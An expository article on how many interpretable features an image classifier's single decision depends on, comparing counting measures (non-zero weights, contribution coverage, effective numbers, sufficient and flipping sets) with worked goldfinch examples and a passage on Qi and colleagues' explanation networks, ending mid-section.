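# How many interpretable features a single classification decision depends on

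## What does it mean for a classification decision to depend on interpretable features?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The list might be seven kinds of skin lesion, 200 species of bird, or the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Most current classifiers are neural networks. They usually get the label right, but they calculate it using millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers try to describe that calculation in terms a person would use. For a photo of a goldfinch, they might say that the label depends on "golden feathers" and "red forehead". These are interpretable features, which many researchers call concepts. An interpretable feature is a quantity that a person can recognise and name, computed from the picture or from the network's internal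 numbers.

Published figures for how many interpretable features a single classification decision depends on range from about five to several thousand. Some of that variation comes from real differences between models, and much of it comes from researchers counting different things.

We can test whether a decision depends on a feature by changing the feature's value, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the label changes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example. The paper's ImageNet classifier labelled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat. The feature "a hat" had the value 2.70 on that picture, and setting it to zero changed the label to "strainer".

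### From pixels to class scores

A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. These intermediate numbers are the activations. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the next-to-last layer holds 2,048 of them. The final step is then very simple. For each class, the network multiplies every activation by a weight that training has fixed, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the class score, or logit, and the class with the highest score wins. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write the step as

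$$y = aW + b,$$

with $a$ for the activations, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for the bias.

So the last step already has the form of an explanation, because each class score is a sum whose terms can be listed. But the list would have 2,048 terms per class, or about two million for all of ImageNet, and most terms would have no name. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) note in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

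Reading only the activations with the largest weights does not help much in understanding a classifier's decisions. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this on an ImageNet classifier with 74% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 58% when they kept only the ten activations with the largest weights, and to 55% when they kept only the others, so neither group alone matches the full model. For a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative sentiment, reading only the top activations would have given a wrong idea of how the model works. The top five alone reached 53% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the rest reached 91%, almost the accuracy of the full model. One of the three activations with the largest weights for positive sentiment responded to negative words.

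Retraining the last layer with a sparsity penalty, a term in the training loss that pushes weights to exactly zero, did work. Wong and colleagues used it to get ImageNet classifiers down to 20 or 30 activations per class. In the layer they tested, the ten with the largest weights accounted for nearly all of the accuracy (70% out of 72%). But the short list was a property of the new layer, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the old one.

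### Where interpretable features come from

A sparse layer has fewer terms, but each one still needs a meaning. Researchers have three main ways to get features that a person can name.

A person can define the feature with examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect photos of a concept, such as striped things, and train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on those photos from its activations on random ones. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. Their method, TCAV, measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small push of the activations in that direction raises the zebra score. It doesn't change the network, but it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to try.

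An algorithm can also search the activations for recurring patterns. Fel and colleagues showed that the main techniques all approximate each picture's activations as a combination of patterns from a shared dictionary, but differ in the combinations they allow. Clustering allows one pattern per picture, non-negative matrix factorisation adds patterns but never subtracts them, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, picks a few patterns from a large learned set. A person or a language model then has to name the patterns. Rocchi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries reproduce the same activations equally well, and that small changes in training produce very different dictionaries. Any count of features therefore depends on which dictionary is used.

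The remaining option is to build the features into the model. A concept bottleneck model predicts these features, called concepts, and then predicts the class from them. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the class prediction depends on the image only through the predicted concepts, so a user can overwrite a wrong concept and get a corrected label. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models to recognise 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The models got about 3% of attribute predictions and 20% to 24% of species predictions wrong, compared with 17.5% of species predictions for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

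Most recent work on counting features uses bottleneck models, a field that has grown quickly. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images, so the findings that follow are mostly about images too. By far the most common final step is linear, so the class score is again a weighted sum. The approaches also now overlap. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extract patterns from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, have a language model name them and label example images, and then train a bottleneck model on those labels.

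### A class score as a sum of contributions

With named features in place of raw activations, the arithmetic of the last step stays the same. The score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, f_j .$$

Here $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$, which varies by picture, and $w_{c,j}$ is the feature's weight for class $c$, which is the same for every picture. Their product is the feature's contribution to that class on that picture. Oikarinen and colleagues, and many later researchers, rescale every feature so that its average over the training pictures is zero. A value of zero then means that a picture has about the usual amount of the feature, and a negative value means that it has less.

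Some invented numbers show how this plays out for the goldfinch, with both biases at zero.

| Feature | Value | Weight, goldfinch | Contribution | Weight, canary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden feathers | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| red forehead | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| webbed feet | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Class score** | | | **3.0** | | **1.0** |

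Goldfinch wins. The absence of webbed feet adds a little to its score, since a negative value times a negative weight is positive. Likewise, in a real bird classifier that Oikarinen and colleagues built, "a red head" contributed most to the label "red-headed woodpecker", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the score. The golden feathers add a full point to the goldfinch score but even more to the canary score, so they count against the goldfinch when the two are compared. Whether the decision "depends on" them is therefore a different question when the alternative is a crow.

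A feature can also be clearly present in the activations and contribute nothing to the decision, so finding which features are present is a separate task from finding which ones matter. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. The activations may well register grass, and a good dictionary will need a grass pattern to describe them, but the network may not use grass to recognise the dog.

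The features that matter also change from one input to the next. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, showed this with a classifier that separates one species of iris from two others, one with smaller petals and one with larger petals. A summary of the whole model would show that petal size matters, but not whether a particular flower was ruled out because its petals were too small or too large. The important features can also vary within a single class. For the "lemon" class of an image network, Fel and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important feature in 90% of the pictures. Other features mattered most in the rest, including "pile of round, yellow objects", and the network was right only 40% of the time when that feature dominated.

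### Explaining a classifier, or replacing it

A short weighted sum of interpretable features may be either the classifier's own last step, as in a concept bottleneck model, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier's output.

A surrogate has to be faithful, meaning that it reproduces what the original computes, including its mistakes. Faithfulness differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels. If the original labels a picture of a goldfinch "canary" and the surrogate labels it "goldfinch", the surrogate is more accurate on that picture but less faithful. Baehrens and colleagues aimed for faithfulness when explaining classifiers that give no probabilities. They built a surrogate and tuned it to match the classifier's labels as often as possible, whether or not those labels were right.

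It is fairly hard to check whether a concept-based explanation is faithful to the model. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that the check requires a surrogate that computes the output from the concepts, and that every simplification made for the reader reduces faithfulness somewhat. They propose testing surrogates by replacing the concepts with random ones, which should lower measured faithfulness. Earlier surrogates failed this test. Using a simple linear surrogate that passes, they found that many visually compelling explanations are not faithful to the model.

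A bottleneck model calculates its decision as a weighted sum of concept values, so the last step needs no separate check that the decision depends on them. But De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the route from image to concept remains a black box, and a concept's value may carry more information about the class than its name suggests. If the bottleneck model was converted from an existing network, its list of features describes the converted model and may not describe the original. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues report 72.2% accuracy for their most concise model and 76.2% for the original network. With those accuracies, the two models could disagree on as few as 4% of the pictures or as many as about half, depending on how far their mistakes overlap, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that they decide for the same reasons.

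### Vocabulary, features per class and features per decision

"This model uses 30 concepts" can refer to at least three different counts. The vocabulary size is the number of features the model may draw on across all classes and pictures. The number of features per class is how many have a non-zero weight for one class. The number of features per decision is how many matter, by some stated measure, when the model classifies one picture. The same model may have a vocabulary of 2,000 features, 30 features per class and 5 per decision.

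The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has a vocabulary of 4,505 concepts. They set its sparsity penalty so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights, for a total of 34,550 out of 4.5 million. A single class score therefore depends on about thirty concepts, but a decision compares the scores of a thousand classes, each with its own set of about thirty. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted the concepts involved in the whole comparison, using a version of this model with 4,521 concepts. They found an average of 4,238 per picture, or 94% of the vocabulary.

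Schrodi and colleagues use a gate that sets a concept to zero when it is only weakly present in a picture. With the gate, each ImageNet classification used an average of 21 concepts out of 3,000. Accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% for the same design without either the gate or a further training adjustment. De Santis and colleagues report about five concepts per decision, from a vocabulary of 2,648. The two counts are not directly comparable, because De Santis and colleagues count the concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution to one class score, averaged over classes and pictures, whereas Schrodi and colleagues count every concept that can affect any of the thousand class scores.

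A class can also need more features than a single decision does, because images of the same class vary. De Santis and colleagues mention pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in a field. The class needs features for both situations, but any one photo needs only some of them. A cap on features per class would limit the variety a model can represent, most of all in a task with few classes. With three classes and an average of five features each, the whole model can use at most fifteen features.

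The number of features matters because a person has to check them. Someone can check whether each of five features is really in the picture and whether it should count, but nobody will do that for 4,238. A short list is also easier to get wrong, because it may omit features that contributed to the decision, as the top ten activations of the ordinary ImageNet network showed. Knab and colleagues describe the same tension for people building models, who need a concept set large enough to solve the task and small enough to inspect. They also find that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the size of the concept set, which favours models with large ones.

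## How do you count the features behind one decision?

Comparing the lengths of two explanations requires a rule for what to count. Researchers use at least half a dozen such rules, which can give very different counts for the same decision. Suppose a bird classifier gives a photo a goldfinch score of 10.0. The bias is zero, and five features make up the whole score.

| Feature | Contribution to goldfinch | Share | Running total |
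|---|---|---|---|
| red forehead | 6.0 | 60% | 60% |
| golden feathers | 2.5 | 25% | 85% |
| pointed beak | 0.8 | 8% | 93% |
| black-and-white tail | 0.5 | 5% | 98% |
| thistle in the background | 0.2 | 2% | 100% |

The runner-up is canary, with a score of 6.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, that score stays fixed, an absent feature contributes zero, and a tie counts as a loss for goldfinch. In a real classifier, the canary score would usually change too, since golden feathers raise both scores.

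The example assumes that the contributions add up exactly to the score, which a linear last step guarantees. For features from earlier in a network, researchers usually have to estimate the contributions, because later layers combine the features nonlinearly. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built ImageNet classifiers that don't need this estimate. For any one picture, each layer is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix that depends on the picture. The class score is therefore an exact sum of feature contributions, whichever layer the features come from. On one picture of a school bus, for instance, a "yellow" feature from an early layer contributes 4.3% of the school bus score.

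### Counting weights

The simplest measure is the number of features with a non-zero weight for the winning class, which is five for the goldfinch. This measure counts the thistle and the red forehead equally, even though the red forehead contributes thirty times more.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned this count into a figure for a whole model, the Number of Effective Concepts, or NEC:

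$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{w_{c,j}\neq 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $k$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. NEC is the average number of features per class. A model with five non-zero weights for goldfinch, nine for canary and one for crow has an NEC of 5. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has an NEC of about 35.

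Srivastava and colleagues wanted NEC to put different bottleneck models on the same scale. Some researchers had kept explanations short by giving the model a small vocabulary and letting every class use all of it, while others had kept a large vocabulary and pushed most of the weights to zero. NEC covers both designs. A model with 30 concepts and no zero weights has an NEC of 30, and so does a model with 3,000 concepts of which each class uses 30. Srivastava and colleagues also intended NEC to control leakage.

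NEC depends only on the weights, so calculating it takes little compute and doesn't require running the model on any pictures. It is also the same for every picture, so a feature with a large weight adds to NEC even for pictures where its value is zero and it contributes nothing.

### Counting contributions

De Santis and colleagues replaced NEC with a count of contributions to avoid the limit of fifteen features that an NEC of 5 puts on a three-class model. The limit is lower still for a yes-or-no classifier with a single output, which would have only five features for all its inputs. Their own skin-lesion model has seven classes and 73 concepts, so at an NEC of 5, at most 35 concepts could influence any decision and at least 38 would have no effect.

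Their measure is the Number of Contributing Concepts, or NCC. Write $u_{(s),c}(x)$ for the $s$-th largest absolute contribution to class $c$ on picture $x$, and choose a coverage level $\tau$. The count for one picture and one class is

$$n_\tau(x,c)=\min\Big\{\kappa:\ \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u_{(s),c}(x)\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{s=1}^{k}u_{(s),c}(x)\Big\},$$

and NCC is the average over all pictures in a dataset $D$ and all classes:

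$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{|D|\,C}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c=1}^{C}n_\tau(x,c).$$

One sorts the contributions by size and adds them up from the largest until the total reaches the coverage level. De Santis and colleagues use 95%. The top three goldfinch features reach 93% and the top four reach 98%, so the count is four. At a coverage level of 80%, it would be two. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the same procedure to measure how large an area of a picture a feature covers, by counting the fewest pixels that account for 80% of the feature's activation.

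The formula uses absolute values because negative contributions also affect the decision. Suppose the bird also had a streaked back, which took 3.0 off the goldfinch score. Goldfinch would still have the highest score, at 7.0, but the total absolute contribution would rise to 13.0 and the count at 95% would go from four to five.

NCC also averages over every class, so on ImageNet, 999 of the 1,000 counts for each picture are for classes the model did not choose. De Santis and colleagues note that one can calculate NCC for the predicted class only. This is closer to what "features per decision" suggests, and may give a different average. NCC also doesn't show how much the count varies between pictures. An NCC of 5 could mean five features for every picture, or two for half of them and eight for the rest.

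Some features may appear in every count. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed features from one of their networks in order of contribution, accuracy fell sharply after a few removals. They traced the drop to a small set of features that contribute to every decision. A coverage count includes these features, although they may do little to explain why the network labels one picture a goldfinch and another a crow.

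### Effective numbers

A coverage count moves in jumps. The goldfinch needs three features at a level of 93% and four at 94%, although nothing about the decision differs between the two. Some measures avoid the cut-off by using all the shares at once. Write $p_j$ for the absolute contribution of feature $j$ divided by the total, so the goldfinch shares are 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The participation ratio is

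$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}=\frac{1}{0.4318}\approx 2.3,$$

and the exponential of the entropy is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big)=e^{1.083}\approx 3.0.$$

Both equal 1 when a single feature makes up the whole score and $n$ when $n$ features contribute equally, so one can read either as an effective number of features. They differ in how much weight they give small contributions. The beak, tail and thistle together make up 15% of the goldfinch score, but 2% of the sum of squares in the participation ratio and 40% of the entropy.

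Other fields use measures related to the participation ratio. *Comparison of Gini index and Tamura coefficient for holographic autofocusing* (2017), an optics paper about finding the distance at which a hologram is in focus, uses the ratio of the ordinary average to the root-mean-square. Squaring that ratio and multiplying by the number of features gives the participation ratio. According to the paper, measures of this kind and the Gini index all meet six standard criteria for a measure of sparsity.

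The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. It is 0 when all features contribute equally and approaches 1 when one feature out of many contributes everything. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) explains it with a graph. Sort the contributions, plot the percentage of features against the percentage of the total that they account for, and take twice the area between this curve and the 45-degree line. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025), which uses the index to measure disparities between groups of people, gives a formula for $d$ shares sorted from largest to smallest:

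$$G=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d+1-2i)\,p_i .$$

For the goldfinch this comes to $(4\times0.60+2\times0.25+0-2\times0.05-4\times0.02)/5\approx0.54$. With five features the highest possible value is 0.8.

The Gini index depends heavily on how many features are on the list. Adding 95 features that contribute nothing raises the goldfinch's Gini index from 0.54 to 0.98 but leaves the participation ratio and the entropy unchanged. Gini figures are therefore only comparable between lists of the same length.

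*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gini index to measure how simple an explanation is. The method extracts concepts from a trained network by non-negative matrix factorisation, with an added penalty when the reconstructed activations lead to different predictions from the original ones. It then scores each concept's importance and calculates the index over the scores. The researcher sets the number of concepts in advance, so the lists can be kept equally long. But a high index doesn't mean that the dominant concept is the right one. For the same rabbit classifier, an older extraction method ranked "head" first and FACE ranked "fur (body)" first, yet both explanations could have the same Gini index.

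### Sets of features that keep or change the decision

The label depends on whether the goldfinch or the canary has the higher score, but these measures leave out the canary's score. Whether that score were 1.0 or 9.9, the goldfinch would still have five non-zero weights, a count of four at 95% coverage and a participation ratio of 2.3. Measures that account for both scores test whether the label stays the same when some of the features are removed.

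In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that rejects papers automatically. The editor might explain a rejection by saying the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about it matters. Those two features form a sufficient set. Or the editor might say the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, in which case the motivation and the number of formulas form a flipping set.

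In the goldfinch example, a set of features is sufficient if goldfinch still beats canary when every other feature contributes zero. No single feature is sufficient, because even the red forehead contributes only 6.0. Three pairs are sufficient: the red forehead with the golden feathers (8.5), the beak (6.8) or the tail (6.5). The forehead and the thistle together only tie with canary. The smallest sufficient set therefore has two features, but "the two features behind this decision" could refer to any of the three pairs.

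The smallest set of features whose removal changes the label contains only the red forehead. Without it, the goldfinch score drops to 4.0 and the label changes to canary. Removing the feathers, beak and tail together also changes the label, with the scores tied at 6.2, but removing any two of the three would not be enough.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) distinguish two meanings of "smallest". A set of features that flips the label is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it also flips the label, and cardinally minimal if no other set with fewer features does. The set of feathers, beak and tail is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because the forehead alone also flips the label. A researcher who reports any subset-minimal set could truthfully answer "one" or "three".

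Logicians have long had a name for such sets. If each feature is either present or absent, the goldfinch decision follows the rule

$$\text{forehead} \wedge (\text{feathers} \vee \text{beak} \vee \text{tail}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The subset-minimal combinations that make such a formula true are its prime implicants, and here they are the three pairs. Barceló and colleagues point out that subset-minimal sufficient sets and prime implicants are the same thing. Other researchers call them abductive explanations, and call flipping sets contrastive explanations. The thistle does not appear in the formula. It has a non-zero weight, so it adds to NEC, but it belongs to no subset-minimal set of either kind.

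The formal definitions are stricter than setting features to zero. For Bassan and colleagues, a set $S$ is sufficient for a classifier $f$ on input $x$ if

$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z,$$

which means that the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ while all the others may take any value at all. A set is a flipping set if at least one choice of new values for its features changes the label. Under these definitions every sufficient set shares a feature with every flipping set. If the two had nothing in common, one could change the flipping set while holding the sufficient set fixed, and the label would have to change and stay the same.

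The choice of permitted values can affect the result even in the small example. Suppose that a missing feature could count against the goldfinch as strongly as its presence counts in favour, so that an unusually pale forehead contributes −6.0. The forehead and beak are no longer sufficient, because the other three features could bring the score down to 3.6. The smallest sufficient set still has two features, but the only pair that works is the forehead and the feathers, which keep the score at 7.0 or higher. The golden feathers can now flip the decision on their own, which they couldn't when the reference value was zero.

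Both counts also depend on the rival's score. With absent features at zero again and the canary at 9.0, goldfinch needs three features to stay ahead, and removing either the forehead or the feathers flips the label. With the canary at 3.0, the forehead alone is sufficient, but flipping the label requires removing two features. A clear win tends to have a small sufficient set and a large flipping set, and a narrow win tends to have the reverse. A small flipping set can be a sign of a close call, so it is weak evidence that the model's score depends on few features.

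### Sets that are sufficient most of the time

A guarantee that covers every possible input can require a very long list of features. Many researchers therefore accept a set that keeps the label with high probability. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a set $S$ as $\delta$-relevant if

$$P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta .$$

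You hold the features in $S$ fixed, draw the others at random, and check that the label stays the same in at least a fraction $\delta$ of the draws.

Suppose that each goldfinch feature outside the set is equally likely to be present or absent. If the red forehead is fixed, the label changes only when the feathers, beak and tail are all absent, which happens one time in eight. Fixing the forehead alone therefore keeps the goldfinch label with a probability of 0.875. That is enough for 85% certainty, but 90% certainty requires a set of two features.

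Explaining a decision can take far fewer features if they only have to make it very likely, not guarantee it. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no features, all of them present. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the decision is positive if the weights of the present features total at least 1,250. Guaranteeing that decision takes 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if each of the other 999 is equally likely to be present or absent, about 500 of them will be present. The chance of fewer than 250 is so small that the first feature alone keeps the decision positive with a probability of at least 0.999999.

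These probabilities depend on how you draw the missing features. Independent coin flips make proofs easier but produce combinations that no real bird has, such as a goldfinch's forehead with none of its other markings. If the features usually occur together in real photos, fixing the forehead alone would preserve the label more than 87.5% of the time. Bassan and colleagues also consider drawing from a fixed set of real examples, which preserves such patterns.

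### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Computing NEC takes one pass over the weights, and computing a coverage count takes one sort per class score. Finding a smallest sufficient or flipping set can be far harder, depending on the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues proved the following for classifiers with yes-or-no features and two classes.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
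|---|---|---|---|
| Find the size of the smallest flipping set | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Find the size of the smallest sufficient set | easy | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | easy | easy | coNP-complete |

"Easy" means that some method solves the problem in a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. No such method exists for the other entries unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

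Counting is easy in a linear model because you can rank the features by how much they help the decision and check whether the top $k$ are sufficient. If they are not, no other $k$ features are either. The same ranking gives the smallest flipping set. In the goldfinch example, finding a sufficient pair takes two steps and finding the flipping set takes one.

This helps with concept bottleneck models that have a linear last layer, but only part of it carries over to many classes whose scores all change. To find the smallest flipping set, one can repeat the sort for each rival class and keep the shortest result. A sufficient set must keep the predicted class ahead of every rival at once, and the feature that best separates a goldfinch from a canary may not help separate it from a crow. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard because it includes the set cover problem as a special case.

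Checking that a proposed change flips a neural network's label takes only one run of the network, but finding the smallest such change is hard. For sufficient sets, even the check is hard, because it must confirm that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the label. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore in the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which complexity theorists believe is harder than NP.

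Counting is easier if we settle for a subset-minimal set, which has no redundant features but may be larger than the smallest set. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) describes a simple method for finding one in trees. The method starts with all the features and removes any that the remaining ones make unnecessary, until no more can be removed. Removing features in a different order may produce a different set.

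Allowing a small probability of error shortens the sets but makes them harder to find. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for neural networks the probabilistic problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete. It is hard partly because there are many candidate sets and partly because calculating the probability for each one is hard. In practice, sampling gives a good estimate of the probability, but finding even an approximately smallest set remains hard. Listing all $d$ features gives a set at most $d$ times the smallest possible size. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to do much better than this, because none can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha>0$.

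Fixing more features can lower the probability that the label stays the same. Subercaseaux and colleagues give a linear example with five features, where fixing the most helpful one keeps the label half the time, and also fixing one that counts against the decision lowers this to three eighths. Dropping features one at a time is therefore unreliable, since a set can look minimal even though a much smaller part of it would reach the required probability. Bassan and colleagues note that when a set only has to keep the label with a given probability, even subset-minimal sets are NP-hard to find for decision trees.

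Looking only for small sets doesn't help either. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, review results showing that the problem is also W[2]-hard in the size of the set. Roughly, this means that researchers don't expect any method to avoid a steep rise in computing time with each extra feature. For example, checking every set of five features out of 300 would mean checking about 20 billion sets.

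Surprisingly, counting the features behind one decision can be harder than counting those in a single set that has to serve for all inputs. Bassan and colleagues proved that adding a feature to such a set never lowers the probability of keeping the label, averaged over all inputs. For a fixed collection of examples, a fast method can therefore find a subset-minimal set, even for a neural network, and can get within a constant factor of the smallest one. For a single decision, they proved that no bounded approximation is possible.

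These are all worst-case results, so the answer for a particular network and picture may still be quick to find. But they mean that when a search on a neural network finds a small sufficient set, there is usually no guarantee that it is the smallest.

### How practical searches cope

For linear models, slightly relaxing the required probability makes it possible to find a smallest set of features quickly. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a person who asks for 95% certainty won't mind getting 94.9997%. Their method picks a random target close to the requested probability, then adds features from most to least helpful, estimating the probability by sampling, until the set reaches the target. With high probability it returns a smallest set for that target, in time roughly proportional to the number of features.

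In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sufficient and flipping sets of named concepts in neural networks. They use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and remove a concept by editing the network's activations. A vocabulary of 300 has $2^{300}$ possible sets. To shorten the search, they assume that restoring a removed concept never moves the label away from the original one, so one run of the network is enough to check whether a set is sufficient. They also use the overlap between sufficient and flipping sets to propose new candidates, and they limit one search to sets of at most two concepts.

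Canizales and colleagues report evidence for the assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the decision. For the goldfinch with the streaked back, the forehead and beak alone give goldfinch a score of 6.8, which is higher than canary's. Restoring the streaks lowers goldfinch's score to 3.8, which is below canary's.

Their searches typically found many sets per picture. For correctly recognised cars, one search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per picture with one way of removing concepts and 92 with another. With a third way, no search found any sufficient sets within the limits for the groups of pictures in their main results. For satellite images of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, the average reached more than 10,000. Interchangeable sets like the three goldfinch pairs are therefore common, and there are often far more than three. The number of sets also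 depends on how a researcher makes a concept "absent".

Koriche and colleagues fix a budget of $k$ features and look for the best explanation within it. Their explanations assign weights to the chosen features, showing the direction and size of each effect, and the weighted sum must match the model's output exactly on the input in question. Ideally, they would minimise how often inputs that the explanation does not distinguish get a different output. This is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for neural networks, so they instead minimise the explanation's average squared error on random variations of the input. They proved that the first error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the second, where a larger $\sigma$ means that the variations stay closer to the original. With five features, the factor is 32 at $\sigma=0$, when every combination of feature values is equally likely, and about 1.9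 at $\sigma=2$. An exact solver finds the best explanation for the sampled variations within seconds on small and medium problems, and a faster approximate method comes within a few hundredths of its error. The user chooses $k$, and the procedure does not show whether it is the right number.

### One decision under every measure

| Measure | Features behind the goldfinch decision |
|---|---|
| Smallest flipping set | 1 |
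| Smallest set that is sufficient with 85% probability | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 2 |
| Fewest features for 80% of the contribution | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.3 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 3.0 |
| Fewest features for 95% of the contribution | 4 |
| Non-zero weights | 5 |

Every row uses the same model, photo and feature set. A paper could truthfully report any number from one to five as the count of features this decision depends on, so the count means little unless the paper also states which measure it used.

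## What did the experiment that arrived at five features per class show?

In 2017, most explanations of image classifiers were heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter most for one label on one picture. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, wanted explanations closer to those people give, for example that an animal is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. Such explanations are short, and each part is a concept that applies to many pictures. The researchers, at Oregon State University, trained small networks to compress 4,096 activations of a bird classifier into a few features, and settled on five per species. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2021, is an early answer to the question of how many recognisable features a class score depends on. The example of the goldfinch with its golden feathers and red forehead comes from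 this paper.

### A separate explanation network for each species

The classifier was a version of VGG19, a standard image network of the time, trained to tell 200 bird species apart. Qi and colleagues left it unchanged and attached an "explanation network" to its first fully connected layer, a late layer with 4,096 activations. The explanation network reduces these to 800 numbers, then 100, and finally $n$ numbers called x-features, with $n$ chosen in advance by the researcher. A weighted sum of the x-features approximates the class score, so the explanation network is a surrogate.

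Each explanation network imitates the score of one species. Qi and colleagues trained one for each of 30 randomly chosen species, so the goldfinch's x-features are separate from those of every other bird. Covering all 200 species at five x-features each would have taken 200 explanation networks and 1,000 x-features.

Qi and colleagues trained the explanation networks without human labels for features such as feathers or foreheads, because they wanted a method that would still work on tasks where people don't know what to look for. After training, they made heatmaps of where each x-feature responded and used them to name it. In their goldfinch picture, the x-feature they read as golden feathers contributed 63.1 to the score, and the one they read as a red forehead contributed 15.2. For a green-tailed towhee, the x-feature they read as green feathers contributed 37.2, and the one they read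 as a red crown contributed 28.5.

### Why imitating the score was not enough

If an explanation network only had to imitate the class score, it could do so with a single x-feature equal to the score. This would be perfectly faithful and explain nothing, since it amounts to saying that a picture has a high goldfinch score because its goldfinch score is high. Qi and colleagues therefore added two more parts to the training loss. Apart from some standard terms that keep the weights small, the loss is

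$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(v^{\top}E(Z^{(i)})-\hat y^{(i)}\big)^2+\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\log(1+q\,Q_k)+\frac{\eta}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l}\sum_{l'\neq l}\left(\frac{E_l^{\top}E_{l'}}{\lVert E_l\rVert\,\lVert E_{l'}\rVert}\right)^2 .$$

The first part measures how badly the explanation network reproduces the class score. For the $i$-th of $M$ training pictures, $Z^{(i)}$ is the list of activations, $E$ turns it into x-features, $v$ holds their weights, and $\hat y^{(i)}$ is the original network's score.

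The second part pushes the x-features to carry more information than the score. Another small network is trained to rebuild the layer's $S=4{,}096$ activations from the x-features, and $Q_k$ is its average squared error on activation $k$. An x-feature that only copies the score leaves large errors, because one number is not enough to rebuild much of the layer. But rebuilding every activation would fill the x-features with information unrelated to the species, so the logarithm favors rebuilding some activations well and others poorly. For two activations with $q=1$, errors of 1 on both give a penalty of $2\ln 2\approx 1.39$, while errors of 0 and 2 give only $\ln 3\approx 1.10$, although the total error is the same.

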